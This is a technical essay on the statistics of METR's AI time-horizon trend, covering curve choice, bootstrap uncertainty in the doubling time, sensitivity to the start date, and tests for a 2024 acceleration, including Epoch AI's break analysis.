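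Those models have since come out, and METR measured them on TH1.1. Horizons were longer there than on TH1, by up to 55% among the five 2025 models METR measured on both. The table therefore adds the full 55% to the sigmoid's predictions and to those of an exponential fitted to eleven of the TH1 records since GPT-4, which doubles every 174 days. The measured horizons come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* and reflect METR's March 2026 correction.

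| Model | Sigmoid | Exponential | Measured horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 4.5 hours | 4.7 hours | about 5.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4.9 hours | 5.9 hours | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 5.1 hours | 7.5 hours | at least 16 hours |

Even after the adjustment, the sigmoid's ceiling is 5.6 hours. Opus 4.6's result alone might not refute it, since METR's interval for that model starts at 5.3 hours. Mythos Preview's result does, because it is above 16 hours, which is already almost three times the ceiling. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable on this suite, but that only makes it uncertain how far above 16 hours the model is.

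The exponential also predicted horizons that were too short, by at least a factor of two for the last two models. The later results are strong evidence against a plateau in 2025, but they don't support a constant growth rate either. They fit better with horizons growing faster in 2026 than the TH1 records had suggested.

### A plateau in two stages

Ge and colleagues also offered a more complicated model that the 2026 results haven't settled. It treats the horizon as the product of two technologies, the base model and the reasoning training that began with OpenAI's o1:

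h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Each technology follows its own sigmoid, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. The fitted turning points are 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, reasoning arrived just as base models were leveling off and kept the total rising. The same account implies that growth will stop unless another breakthrough follows.

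The idea is reasonable and resembles the stacked S-curves of the 1960s forecasters. The evidence for it is thin. When Ge and colleagues replaced the two sigmoids with exponentials, the mean squared error rose from 204 to 2,875, which they take as support for the sigmoids. But the exponential version reduces to METR's single exponential when γ₂ is zero, and METR's curve had an error of 340. Minimizing this error would therefore have given 340 or less. Ge and colleagues instead fitted the models to the successes and failures on individual tasks, so the error in minutes is a poor way to choose between them.

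They also prove a theorem about a product of evenly spaced sigmoids, which grows exponentially at first and levels off after the last turning point. On a logarithmic chart, the slope of such a product can only fall, because it is a sum of terms that all shrink with time. METR's measured slope has risen, with a doubling time of 196 days when measured from 2019 and 89 days when measured from 2024. The fitted model can speed up because its reasoning term switches on partway through, a feature the theorem doesn't include.

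The two-part model and METR's exponential give similar projections until about 3 July 2026. A line that doubles every 196 days from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes reaches 6.4 hours by then, or 9.9 hours with the 55% adjustment. Mythos Preview had passed both figures in April, so both projections were too low before they separated. The predicted plateau comes later, when horizons are too long for TH1.1 to measure. METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks, and according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially. This is evidence against a sharp stop in mid-2026, at least for work that a computer can check, but five months is too short to rule out a gradual slowdown.

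### Four curves that fit about equally well

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a LessWrong post, reanalyzes the TH1.1 results to compare four curves for AI ability over time. Its Bayesian model estimates each AI's ability and each task's difficulty together. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, but two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. The four curves are a straight line, which means exponential growth in the horizon; a quadratic; a power of time, which can bend either way; and an S-curve with a ceiling.

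The post scores each curve by how much probability it gives to results left out of the fit. A lead of one point means that a curve gave the left-out results 2.7 times as much probability in total. The four curves finished within about 6 points of one another, over roughly 3,000 combinations of model and task, and the post treats them as fitting equally well. Their forecasts are quite different:

| Curve for ability | Parameters | 50% horizon reaches one month (95% interval) | 50% horizon reaches 125 years (95% interval) |
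|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power of time | 3 | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | 3 | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| S-curve | 4 | almost never | almost never |

The 125-year threshold comes from a forecast of when AI could automate coding. Switching from the straight line to the quadratic brings the date of reaching it forward by 31 months, more than the full width of the straight line's interval. Reporting only one curve's interval leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of curve, which is at least as large.

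The straight line's doubling time is 4.3 months, with an interval from 3.7 to 5.1, close to METR's 131 days. The other three curves have no single doubling time. The fitted power curve bends upward, so the data favor acceleration over deceleration within that family, although the S-curve does about as well as the others. The post also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The estimate of that date hardly moved from the range assumed at the start, so the data contained almost no information about it.

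METR's Thomas Kwa objected in the comments that the horizons go back to 2019, and guessed that only the straight line and a slightly upward-bending power curve would fit the whole period well. The author then added the TH1 data, and the four scores came out even closer, within about 3 points of each other. But with the older models included, the series has a visible kink that no single smooth curve fits well. The four curves therefore fit about equally well, but all four may be wrong in the same place. A line with a break might fit better than all of them, which raises the question of what start date to use for the trend.

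The post also argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because the hard tasks of a given length lower the average success rate. This dispute mostly concerns the height of the trend line. Kwa replied that METR's curve already reflects the mix of easy and hard tasks at each length. A statistician who works with METR reported that a similar Bayesian model gave recent leading models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

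### Tests that can separate the curves

The simplest check is to plot the residuals, the distances of the points from the line, against the date. If the line is right, the residuals should show no pattern. If the true curve bends upward, they tend to be positive at both ends and negative in the middle. In the eight-model fit, the first GPT-4 lies well above the line, the next three models lie below it, and three of the last four lie above it. This matches the pattern of an upward bend, which can't be seen from the R-squared of 0.91.

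A bend in the residuals can also come from the measuring scale. The series climbs quickly from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Part of that climb crosses the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, where steady improvement looks like a spurt. Lewis argues more generally that nobody can tell exponential progress from a stall without a scale on which every step means the same amount of improvement.

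A stronger test is to fit each curve to the older models and see how well it predicts the newer ones. Adding a quadratic term to the eight-model line raises R-squared from 0.91 to 0.96, which looks like good evidence of acceleration. The comparison changes when Opus 4.5 is left out of the fit:

| Fit to the seven models up to GPT-5 | R-squared | Prediction for Opus 4.5 | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
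| Straight line | 0.89 | 265 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Quadratic | 0.98 | 1,076 minutes | 320 minutes |

The quadratic fits the past much better than the straight line, but it misses the next model by a factor of more than three, while the line comes within 17%. This is the overfitting that Kwa and colleagues were worried about. Leaving out each of the eight models in turn gives similar typical prediction errors, 1.23 doublings for the line and 1.16 for the quadratic. But most of those tests predict a model that falls between known ones, while a forecaster needs to predict beyond the last one. The scores in the Bayesian reanalysis have the same limitation, because they leave out individual task results and keep the latest models in the fit.

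One new model is rarely enough to tell which curve is better. Fitted to all eight models, the straight line predicts 6.9 hours for Opus 4.6 and the quadratic predicts 18 hours. METR measured about 12, and both predictions lie inside its interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If each prediction has a standard error of one doubling, the measured value is only 1.1 times as probable under the quadratic as under the line. Comparing probabilities is better than counting hits and misses because it gives a vague forecast less credit than a precise one when both are right.

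Curves that make more extreme predictions are easier to test. A LessWrong commenter noted that the faster-than-exponential curve in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of that year. METR's figure for Opus 4.5 was 42 minutes, 2.5 doublings lower.

Milder curves also diverge over time. By late November 2026, a year after Opus 4.5, the eight-model line reaches 32 hours and the quadratic reaches about 630, a gap of more than four doublings. One reasonably precise measurement at that date would rule out at least one of them. TH1.1 can't provide that measurement, because METR doesn't trust the suite above 16 hours and both predictions are far higher.

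## Putting an uncertainty interval on the doubling time

METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. At the fast end, the time horizon grows almost 11-fold a year, and at the slow end less than 5-fold. The interval comes from a bootstrap, in which METR refits the trend many times on randomly resampled results and records how much the doubling time varies. This captures uncertainty from the particular tasks METR used, but it treats the list of models and the start date as fixed.

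### METR's three-level bootstrap

METR's tasks come in families, one of which asks for crossword puzzles of different sizes. A model that can make one of these puzzles can probably make the others, so ten crossword tasks give less information than ten unrelated ones. METR therefore resamples families, then tasks within each family, then runs of each task.

1. Draw task families at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original suite. TH1.1 has 79 families, and a typical draw contains about 50 of them, some more than once.
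2. Within each of those families, draw tasks in the same way.
3. For each of those tasks, draw from the model's runs in the same way.
4. Refit the success curves to get a new horizon for every model.
5. Refit the line through the new horizons and write down its doubling time.

Kwa and colleagues calculated a doubling time from each of 10,000 samples. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th percentile of these doubling times to the 97.5th, so it leaves out the lowest 250 and the highest 250.

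| Estimate | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2019 to early 2025 | 212 days | 171 to 249 | 2.8× to 4.4× |
| METR, TH1, since 2019 | 196 days | 162 to 223 | 3.1× to 4.8× |
| METR, TH1, since 2023 | 165 days | 129 to 211 | 3.3× to 7.1× |
| METR, TH1.1, since 2023 | 131 days | 107 to 161 | 4.8× to 10.6× |
| METR, since 2024 | 109 days (TH1), 89 days (TH1.1) | not given | |

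In its TH1.1 announcement, METR gave no intervals for the trends since 2024. Those trends cover the shortest period, so they probably need intervals most.

The straight-line fit in the Bayesian reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, gives a doubling-time interval of similar width, about 113 to 155 days.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, not from random variation between runs. When METR reran five models on the TH1 tasks with different testing software, the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 289 minutes to 270, a small change compared with its bootstrap interval of 104 to 1,285 minutes. GPT-4o had the largest proportional change, from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, which was still well inside its interval.

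Extra runs on the same tasks would therefore add little information. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated attempts at a task usually have the same outcome. In 83% of model-task combinations, the attempts all succeed or all fail. That share would be about 60% if attempts were independent and success rates depended only on task length. Counting every run as separate evidence would therefore make the interval too narrow. METR's bootstrap avoids this by drawing whole task families and tasks before runs.

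### Why the slope is better known than any one horizon

In TH1.1, Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The upper bound is more than four times the lower, and the TH1 interval was even wider. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* wrote that there "simply isn't enough data for reliable conclusions". That is fair for Opus 4.5's own horizon, but the trend is less uncertain.

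Part of the reason is that the horizon doubled 6.5 times between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, so an error of half a doubling in one model's horizon is small compared with the total growth.

Models also share much of their error, because METR tests them on the same tasks. If the sampled tasks happen to be easy and this raises every logarithm by the same amount, the whole line moves up but its slope doesn't change, because the distances from the average date, x − x̄, add up to zero in the least-squares formula.

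Only the part of the error that differs between models can tilt the line. If the models' errors have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the slope is roughly √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors. These are the results for the eight-model example, with the size of each model's error taken from its TH1.1 interval:

| Correlation between the models' errors | 95% interval for the doubling time |
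|---|---|
| 0 | 114 to 154 days |
| 0.4 | 117 to 148 days |
| 0.75 | 122 to 142 days |
| 0.9 | 125 to 138 days |

Kwa and colleagues compared how much better or worse each model did on a task than the task's length predicted, and found an average correlation of 0.40 between models. If the errors in the horizons are about as correlated, the second row is the best guide.

METR's published interval, from 107 to 161 days, is wider than any of these. The comparison is rough because METR used a somewhat different list of models, but the published interval doesn't seem to reflect the cancellation. According to METR's March 2026 note on its modeling assumptions, the bootstrap resamples separately for each model, so an easy draw of tasks for GPT-4 can be paired with a hard draw for Opus 4.5. If METR calculates the trend's interval from those samples, the interval probably overstates the error that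 comes from the choice of tasks.

Even if every model got the same draw of tasks, the errors in their horizons would not fully cancel. GPT-4's horizon depends mostly on tasks that take people a few minutes, and Opus 4.5's on tasks that take hours. A suite can easily have unusually easy short tasks and unusually hard long ones, which would raise GPT-4's horizon and lower Opus 4.5's.

The same difference between trend and height appears on another benchmark. *WeirdML time horizons* compares language models' guesses of how long tasks take humans with the author's own estimates for three tasks, and the guesses look much too high. It therefore puts little weight on the horizons themselves but considers the trend much more robust.

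### Errors that affect only the newest models

An error that affects only the newest models' measurements doesn't cancel, because it moves one end of the line. These models are also the hardest to measure, since METR has few tasks that they fail. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that would take people more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. The five it never solved are among the few tasks that show where its success rate drops. A bootstrap sample that misses most of them gives a much longer horizon, which helps explain why the model's interval extends from 5.3 hours to 66 hours.

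How far an error in one model moves the slope follows from the least-squares formula:

change in slope = (x − x̄) × (change in y) / Σ(x − x̄)²

Suppose Opus 4.5's horizon should be 35% shorter, which is the largest cut METR found from choosing a different success curve. Its logarithm falls by 0.62 doublings. Opus 4.5 is 386 days after the average date of the eight models, so the slope changes by

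386 × (−0.62) / 827,434 = −0.00029 doublings per day

The slope falls from 0.00763 to 0.00734, and the doubling time rises from 131 days to 136. The same cut matters much more in a shorter series:

| Models in the fit | Doubling time as measured | With Opus 4.5 cut by 35% |
|---|---|---|
| All eight, from March 2023 | 131 days | 136 days |
| Five records from 2024 on | 90 days | 98 days |
| Four records from 2025 on | 120 days | 161 days |

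In the last row, growth falls from about 8-fold a year to less than 5-fold because of one model.

Opus 4.6 has an even wider interval. Adding it to the five records from 2024 on, at METR's estimate of about 12 hours, gives a doubling time of 91 days. With the other models unchanged, using the bottom of its interval gives 102 days, or about 12-fold growth a year, and using the top gives 75 days, or about 29-fold growth.

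### METR's note on its modeling assumptions

The fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 came from a regularized regression, which penalized large values of β, the steepness of the success curve, and so made every curve slightly too flat.

A strong model passes most of the tasks, so its success rate falls to 50% near the long end of the suite, and a flatter curve puts that point at a longer task length. For a weak model, the 50% point is near the short end, and a flatter curve puts it at a shorter length. The mistake therefore lengthened the horizons of the strongest models and tended to shorten those of the weakest. Correcting it cut some of the strongest models' horizons by up to 20%. Both errors made growth look faster than it was.

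The bootstrap could not have revealed this because every refit included the same penalty, which shifted all the doubling times in the same direction. A bootstrap measures how much an estimate varies between samples, and a mistake present in all of them doesn't add to that variation.

METR then tried other analysis choices that it considered about as reasonable as its own. Most of them also affect the newest models more than the rest:

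| Change to the analysis | Newest models' 50% horizons | Older models' 50% horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Different success curve | up to 35% shorter | generally smaller changes |
| Private tasks only | 40% shorter for Opus 4.6 | mostly within 5 to 10%, in either direction |
| No task longer than 8 hours | 10 to 15% shorter | smaller changes |
| Correction for noise in the human times | about 30% shorter, but anywhere from 0 to 60% | little change before Opus 4.5 |

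For Opus 4.6, the longest horizon from a reasonable success curve was about 1.5 times the shortest.

METR's analyst worried most about noise in the human times. The analyst estimates in the note that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. For tasks without a usable human time, METR relied on estimates, 80% of which are within a factor of four. In TH1.1, 26 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more rely on such estimates.

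Random noise in the estimates of task length makes the longest tasks look too long. Some tasks rated at 20 hours really take 20 hours, and others take 10 but were overestimated. Few really take 40, because the suite has almost no tasks that long. A model that solves the tasks rated longest therefore gets credit for lengths that are, on average, too high.

To estimate the size of this bias, METR used SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"). The analyst adds noise to the human times, measures how much the horizons grow, and extends that relationship backward to estimate what the horizons would be with no noise. For Opus 4.6, this cut the horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. But the result is very uncertain, because adding as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the model's horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

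These corrections overlap, so their percentages can't be added. The noise correction cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 36% on METR's usual curve, but by only 6% on a curve with a single β for all models, because that curve had already given Opus 4.6 a shorter horizon. Using only private tasks and also correcting for noise gave 5 hours 20 minutes, 55% below the published figure. If that were the right value for Opus 4.6, and the other horizons stayed the same, the doubling time from 2024 on would be 102 days, not 91. Adding Opus 4.6 to all eight models gives a doubling time of 126 days if its horizon is 12 hours and 134 days if it is 5 hours 20 minutes.

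METR found that reasonable choices mostly kept the horizons inside their published intervals. It still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. But the smaller errors matter more for the doubling time than this comparison suggests, because the error from an unlucky choice of tasks partly cancels between models, while nearly all the corrections in the March note would shorten the newest horizons and make the trend less steep.

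### Uncertainty in the human times

METR's note left the noise in the human times unresolved. On 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler published a reanalysis that carries this uncertainty through to the doubling time. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while including the uncertainty widened the intervals for the horizons by 14%.

ErnestScribbler also took account of people's failed attempts. METR averages only the successful ones, although a person giving up on a task after five hours is some evidence that the task is long. For HCAST, the largest group of tasks in the original suite, Kwa and colleagues kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460. Counting the failures raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47%.

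Such large increases barely change the doubling time because they are similar for all models. The most uneven case in which the newer model gains more would be a 28% rise in GPT-4's horizon and a 47% rise in Opus 4.5's. Growth between the two models would then increase by only 0.2 doublings, and the doubling time between them would fall from 151 days to 147.

The result is also consistent with METR's noise correction. Cutting only Opus 4.5's horizon by 30% changes the doubling time by about 3% in the eight-model fit and 6% in the fit from 2024 on. The 10% limit may not hold for a fit that uses only models from 2025.

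The one bias that ErnestScribbler could not test for is that stronger people may have been given the harder tasks. This bias would grow with task length, so it wouldn't cancel out of the doubling time. If ordinary professionals needed 50% more time on the tasks that determine the horizons of the five 2025 models, and the same time on the shorter tasks, the eight-model doubling time would be 119 days instead of 131. Correcting for this bias would make METR's published trend faster, unlike most of the corrections in the March note.

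### What the interval leaves out

METR describes its bootstrap intervals as the likelihood of getting the same estimate with an entirely new set of tasks. They don't cover several other things that could have been different:

- **The models.** Every refit uses the same ones. If a developer had released a model three months later, or METR had skipped it, the interval would take no notice.
- **The inclusion rule.** METR chooses the state-of-the-art models once, before resampling. In a different draw of tasks, another model might have held the record.
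- **The start date.** The 89 days METR finds since 2024 are well outside the interval for the trend since 2023, 107 to 161 days. In the first paper, models from 2024 alone gave 104 days, far below the interval of 171 to 249 for the full series.
- **The kind of tasks.** The bootstrap draws from the tasks METR already has, so it can't show what a suite with different kinds of work would give. When METR changed the suite, the doubling time since 2023 went from 165 days to 131, close to the bottom of the old interval, although most of the tasks were the same.

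The interval of 107 to 161 days applies only to METR's 2023 trend. The 89-day estimate covers a different period, so it can fall outside the interval without contradicting it.

### Treating the models as a sample

Ordinary regression offers a simple way to include the models. It uses the scatter of the points around the line to estimate how much the slope would vary if another set of models had come out on the same dates. The squared distances in the eight-model fit add up to 4.61. Dividing by 6 (eight models minus the two quantities in the line) and taking the square root gives a typical scatter of 0.88 doublings. The standard error of the slope is then

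0.88 / √827,434 = 0.00096 doublings per day

With only eight points, a 95% interval extends 2.45 standard errors on either side of the estimated slope. The interval is 0.0053 to 0.0100 for the slope, and 100 to 190 days for the doubling time. This is much wider than the 114 to 154 days from measurement error alone, because some models really are better or worse than the trend.

Even this interval may be too narrow, because the regression formula assumes that each model's distance from the line is independent of its neighbors'. But consecutive models often come from the same developer and use similar methods, so if one is above the trend, the next is likely to be too.

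An analyst can also bootstrap the models by repeatedly drawing eight from the list with replacement and refitting the line. If only record models count, the analyst should draw from all the models and reapply that rule in each sample, rather than draw from a finished list of records, because the records can change with the sample. Without o3, for example, Claude Opus 4 becomes a record model because its 101-minute horizon is then longer than every earlier one.

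Bootstrapping works poorly with eight models. About a third of the samples would omit the first GPT-4, so the interval would depend mainly on how often that one influential model was drawn.

Leaving out one model at a time is easier to interpret. For the eight models, this gives doubling times from 104 to 138 days. That range is not a 95% interval, because removing one model changes the data much less than drawing a new set would. The jackknife formula converts the leave-one-out slopes into a standard error, here 0.0019 doublings per day, which gives a 95% interval of 88 to 257 days. The first GPT-4 accounts for more than four fifths of the jackknife variance. For a series this short, readers learn more from the name of the influential model than from the jackknife interval.

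### Refitting under every combination of choices

No form of resampling covers a choice that the analyst makes only once. The alternative is to list the defensible options at each step, fit every combination and report all the results, a procedure known as multiverse analysis. For the eight models, take two start dates, two inclusion rules (all models or records only), two fitting methods and two values for Opus 4.5's horizon. That makes sixteen fits. These are the eight that use records only:

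| Start | Method | Opus 4.5 as measured | Opus 4.5 cut by 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Least squares | 131 days | 137 days |
| March 2023 | Boundary line | 148 days | 148 days |
| 2024 | Least squares | 90 days | 98 days |
| 2024 | Boundary line | 74 days | 74 days |

The other eight differ from these by less than a day, because Opus 4 is the only model that wasn't a record. The doubling times range from 74 to 148 days, which correspond to about 31-fold and 5.5-fold growth a year. Every fit that starts in 2024 gives a doubling time below METR's interval of 107 to 161 days, and every fit that starts in 2023 gives one inside it.

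The doubling time depends most on the start date. Moving it from 2023 to 2024 shortens the least-squares doubling time by 41 days and halves the boundary line's doubling time. Changing the fitting method shifts the doubling time by about 16 days in either direction, and the cut to Opus 4.5 adds at most 8 days.

The range from 74 to 148 days is not a probability interval, and taking percentiles of the sixteen results would not make it one. The options aren't equally plausible. For example, few analysts would choose the boundary line from 2024 on as their main estimate, since it goes through only GPT-4o and o3. How many of the results are high or low also depends on which options the analyst thought to list. Adding a third start date in late 2024 would shift the average without adding any evidence.

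Each fit also has sampling error, which the table leaves out. An analyst with METR's run data could apply the three-level bootstrap to every combination of start date, inclusion rule and fitting method, using the same draw of tasks for all the models so that shared errors cancel. The analyst could then publish a labeled interval for each combination, and readers who reject one of the choices could ignore the intervals that depend on it.

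## Choosing the start date and testing for a change of slope

No other single choice moves METR's doubling time as much as the start date. METR gives these estimates for the two versions of its task suite:

| Models released since | TH1 | TH1.1 | Growth per year, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9× |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

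METR never ran GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on TH1.1, so the 2019 row uses these models' TH1 horizons in both columns. Moving the start from 2019 to 2024 more than halves the TH1.1 doubling time. Switching from TH1 to TH1.1 changes the doubling time by at most 35 days.

Progress may have sped up around 2024, in which case the 196-day trend averages the old pace with the new one and understates the current pace. Or the pace may never have changed, and analysts who chose 2024 after seeing the data may have fitted a few models that were above the trend by chance.

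### The flat months before GPT-4o

Kwa and colleagues suspected a speedup in their first paper, where the models from 2024 gave a doubling time of 104 days. They had only six models for 2024 and 2025 and left the question to later work. In August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, which suggests a later and milder acceleration.

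Both doubling times for 2024, 104 and 185 days, can be calculated from the same horizons. On TH1, the best horizon rose from 8.5 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to 39 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. That is 2.2 doublings in 407 days, or 185 days each. Starting instead from GPT-4o, whose horizon was 9.2 minutes in May 2024, gives 2.1 doublings in 218 days, or 104 days each. The 185-day figure is longer because it includes the six months before GPT-4o, when the best horizon hardly grew.

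A start date just after a flat stretch leaves that stretch out of the trend. Analysts can avoid this by including the model that held the record on the start date. In the TH1.1 example, the five records set from 2024 on have a doubling time of 90 days. Adding the November 2023 version of GPT-4, which still held the record when 2024 began, lengthens the doubling time to 104 days.

Models released since August 2025 support a pace at least as fast as Greenblatt's figure for that year. Across the four TH1.1 records from 2025, the time horizon doubles every 120 days. Adding Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 with a time horizon of 12 hours, shortens the doubling time to 109 days, although it could be anywhere from 70 to 150 days given the interval for that one model's horizon.

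### Evidence for a real acceleration

The best evidence comes from models that didn't exist when Kwa and colleagues raised the possibility in March 2025. Suppose a forecaster had started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes and extended both of their doubling times, 212 days for the full series and 104 days for 2024:

| Model | Forecast at 212 days | Forecast at 104 days | Measured, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
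| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 103 min | 179 min | 214 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 146 min | 370 min | 320 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3.1 hours | 10 hours | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | about 4 hours | about 15 hours | at least 16 hours |

The faster forecast is within about 20% for the first three models, while the slower one is too low by a factor of two to four. TH1.1 probably makes the faster forecast look slightly better, since the new suite raised GPT-5's horizon much more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. But the faster forecast is also closer on TH1 for both GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. Its accuracy on these later models is much stronger evidence than a good fit to the 2024 models, because nobody could have chosen the start date to suit the later results.

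The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, cites the TH1.1 update as confirmation that growth has sped up, from about 3-fold a year before 2024 to about 10-fold a year recently. It attributes the speedup to reinforcement learning, a stage of training for which companies had used little computing power and which they could scale up quickly. The post predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of companies' computing power and can no longer grow as fast.

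### Evidence for a few noisy points

Chance could still explain much of the gap between the 131-day and 90-day trends. The eight models in the worked example scatter around their line by 0.88 doublings. If that line were the true trend, the slope through five models with the release dates of the 2024 and 2025 records would have a standard error of

0.88 / √178,315 = 0.0021 doublings per day

The five-model slope is 0.0035 doublings per day steeper than the eight-model slope, a difference of 1.7 standard errors. Differences of that size are not rare, and an analyst who tries several start dates has several chances to find one. However, a real bend in the trend would add to the scatter and so increase the standard error, making the difference look more like chance than it is.

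The recent speedup is also less pronounced in the 80% horizons. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* saw stagnation after GPT-4 in METR's 80% chart, then a rapid rise, then a return to the earlier slope after o3. Another noted that Opus 4.6 lay roughly on a straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2 at 80%, despite its surprisingly high 50% horizon. A third argued that noise had inflated the recent 50% estimates, and cited METR staff who suspected the same. If METR's success curve is too flat, that alone could produce this difference between the 50% and 80% horizons. Without a better curve, the 80% chart is a reason to be cautious about the newest 50% horizons, but it does not disprove the speedup.

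### Testing one line against two

A break test compares a single line with two lines that meet at a break date:

log₂(horizon) = a + b × date + c × max(0, date − break date)

The last term is zero until the break date. After that date, the slope is b + c, so c is the change of slope, and setting c to zero gives the single line.

For the eight TH1.1 models, the best break date is 7 March 2024. Adding the break lowers the sum of squared distances from 4.61 to 0.68 and raises R-squared from 0.91 to 0.99. After the break, the horizon doubles every 91 days. Before it, the horizon is almost flat because the only two models are both versions of GPT-4, and the first line passes exactly through them.

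Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test has to charge for the extra parameters. A common way is the Akaike information criterion (AIC), where lower is better:

AIC = n × ln(sum of squares / n) + 2k

Here n is the number of models and k is the number of fitted quantities, which is two for the single line and four for the joined lines, counting the break date. For the eight models, the joined lines score better by 11 points. But a penalty of 2 per fitted quantity is too small for so few data. The standard small-sample correction increases the penalty and also counts the size of the scatter as a fitted quantity. With this correction the single line scores better by 13 points, so this test can't settle the question with only eight models.

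If an analyst fixes the break date in advance, an ordinary 5% test finds a false break in 5% of straight trends. Trying every date and keeping the best one raises that error rate, but far less than in proportion to the number of dates tried. The tests aren't independent, since moving the break by a week barely changes the fit.

The statistician Robert Davies derived an upper limit on the false-alarm rate for tests of this kind. For many evenly spaced models, with the break allowed anywhere in the middle 80% of the period, the limit is 23%. To bring the rate back to 5%, the change of slope has to be about 2.6 standard errors from zero, rather than the usual 1.96. With real release dates, the safest approach is to simulate many straight trends with realistic scatter, find the best break in each, and count how often the improvement in fit is at least as large as in the real data.

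### Epoch AI's test on its capability index

The best-documented test is the one Epoch AI ran on its capability index, the ECI. The regular index starts in 2023, so Epoch AI extended it back to December 2021. It took the 17 record models out of 149, tried 5,000 break dates, and kept the date with the smallest sum of squares. It then repeated the whole procedure on resampled data to get intervals:

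| | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Break date | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |
| Slope before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Speedup | 1.85× | 1.3× to 3.1× |

The joined lines beat the single line by 5.2 points of AIC, which Epoch AI converts to an evidence ratio of 13.5 to 1. They also did better in 90% of the resampled datasets. The small-sample correction lowers the ratio to about 2 to 1. In an ordinary test that takes the break date as given, the probability of so large an improvement by chance is about 0.7%. Davies's limit, which allows for the search over dates, raises it to roughly 4%. After these corrections there is still evidence of a break, but it is much weaker than a ratio of 13.5 to 1 would imply.

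The size of the speedup also depends on where the series starts. The record rose by 14.6 points between December 2021 and March 2022, by 7.2 in the following year, and by only 0.8 in the year after GPT-4. Epoch AI's early slope of 8.3 therefore averages a period of rapid growth with one of almost none. Refitting the published scores without the four records from before 2023 puts the break no later than the end of February 2024, with a slope of about 1 point a year before that date and 16 after it. This raises the speedup from less than twofold to about twelvefold. Epoch AI notes that leaving out the pre-2023 data doesn't substantially change its conclusions, which is true of the existence of the break and the later slope but not of the size of the speedup.

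Epoch AI also applied the break test to METR's horizons and found a 40% acceleration in October 2024, seven months later than the best break in the eight-model example. There is therefore better evidence that the slope changed during 2024 than that it changed in any particular month, so explanations that depend on which model came out just before the break deserve little weight.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each of four capability measures and checked how well they predicted the next six months. Three of the four showed acceleration: the ECI, METR's horizon and an index built from mathematics benchmarks. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, with a jump between the lines and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Splitting models by type avoids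 having to search for a break date, but Epoch AI chose this split after seeing how the series had turned out.

The conclusions held under four ways of defining the frontier. One of these spread each gain evenly over the days between records, so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress.

The exception was WeirdML, where a single straight line predicted best. Models tested on it get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. The data also cover only about a year of models released before reasoning models, too short a period to detect a break reliably. Epoch AI cautions that the other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Their agreement is good evidence of a speedup on that kind of work, but weaker evidence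 of a speedup on other tasks.

### Different companies, different breaks

A break in the frontier can come from one company. The LessWrong user nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), argued in late 2026 that the 2024 break in the ECI was an acceleration by OpenAI, which then set most of the records. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. The scores published by Epoch AI bear this out:

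| Company | From | To | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 2 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini (September 2024) | GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 16 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 (July 2023) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 11 |
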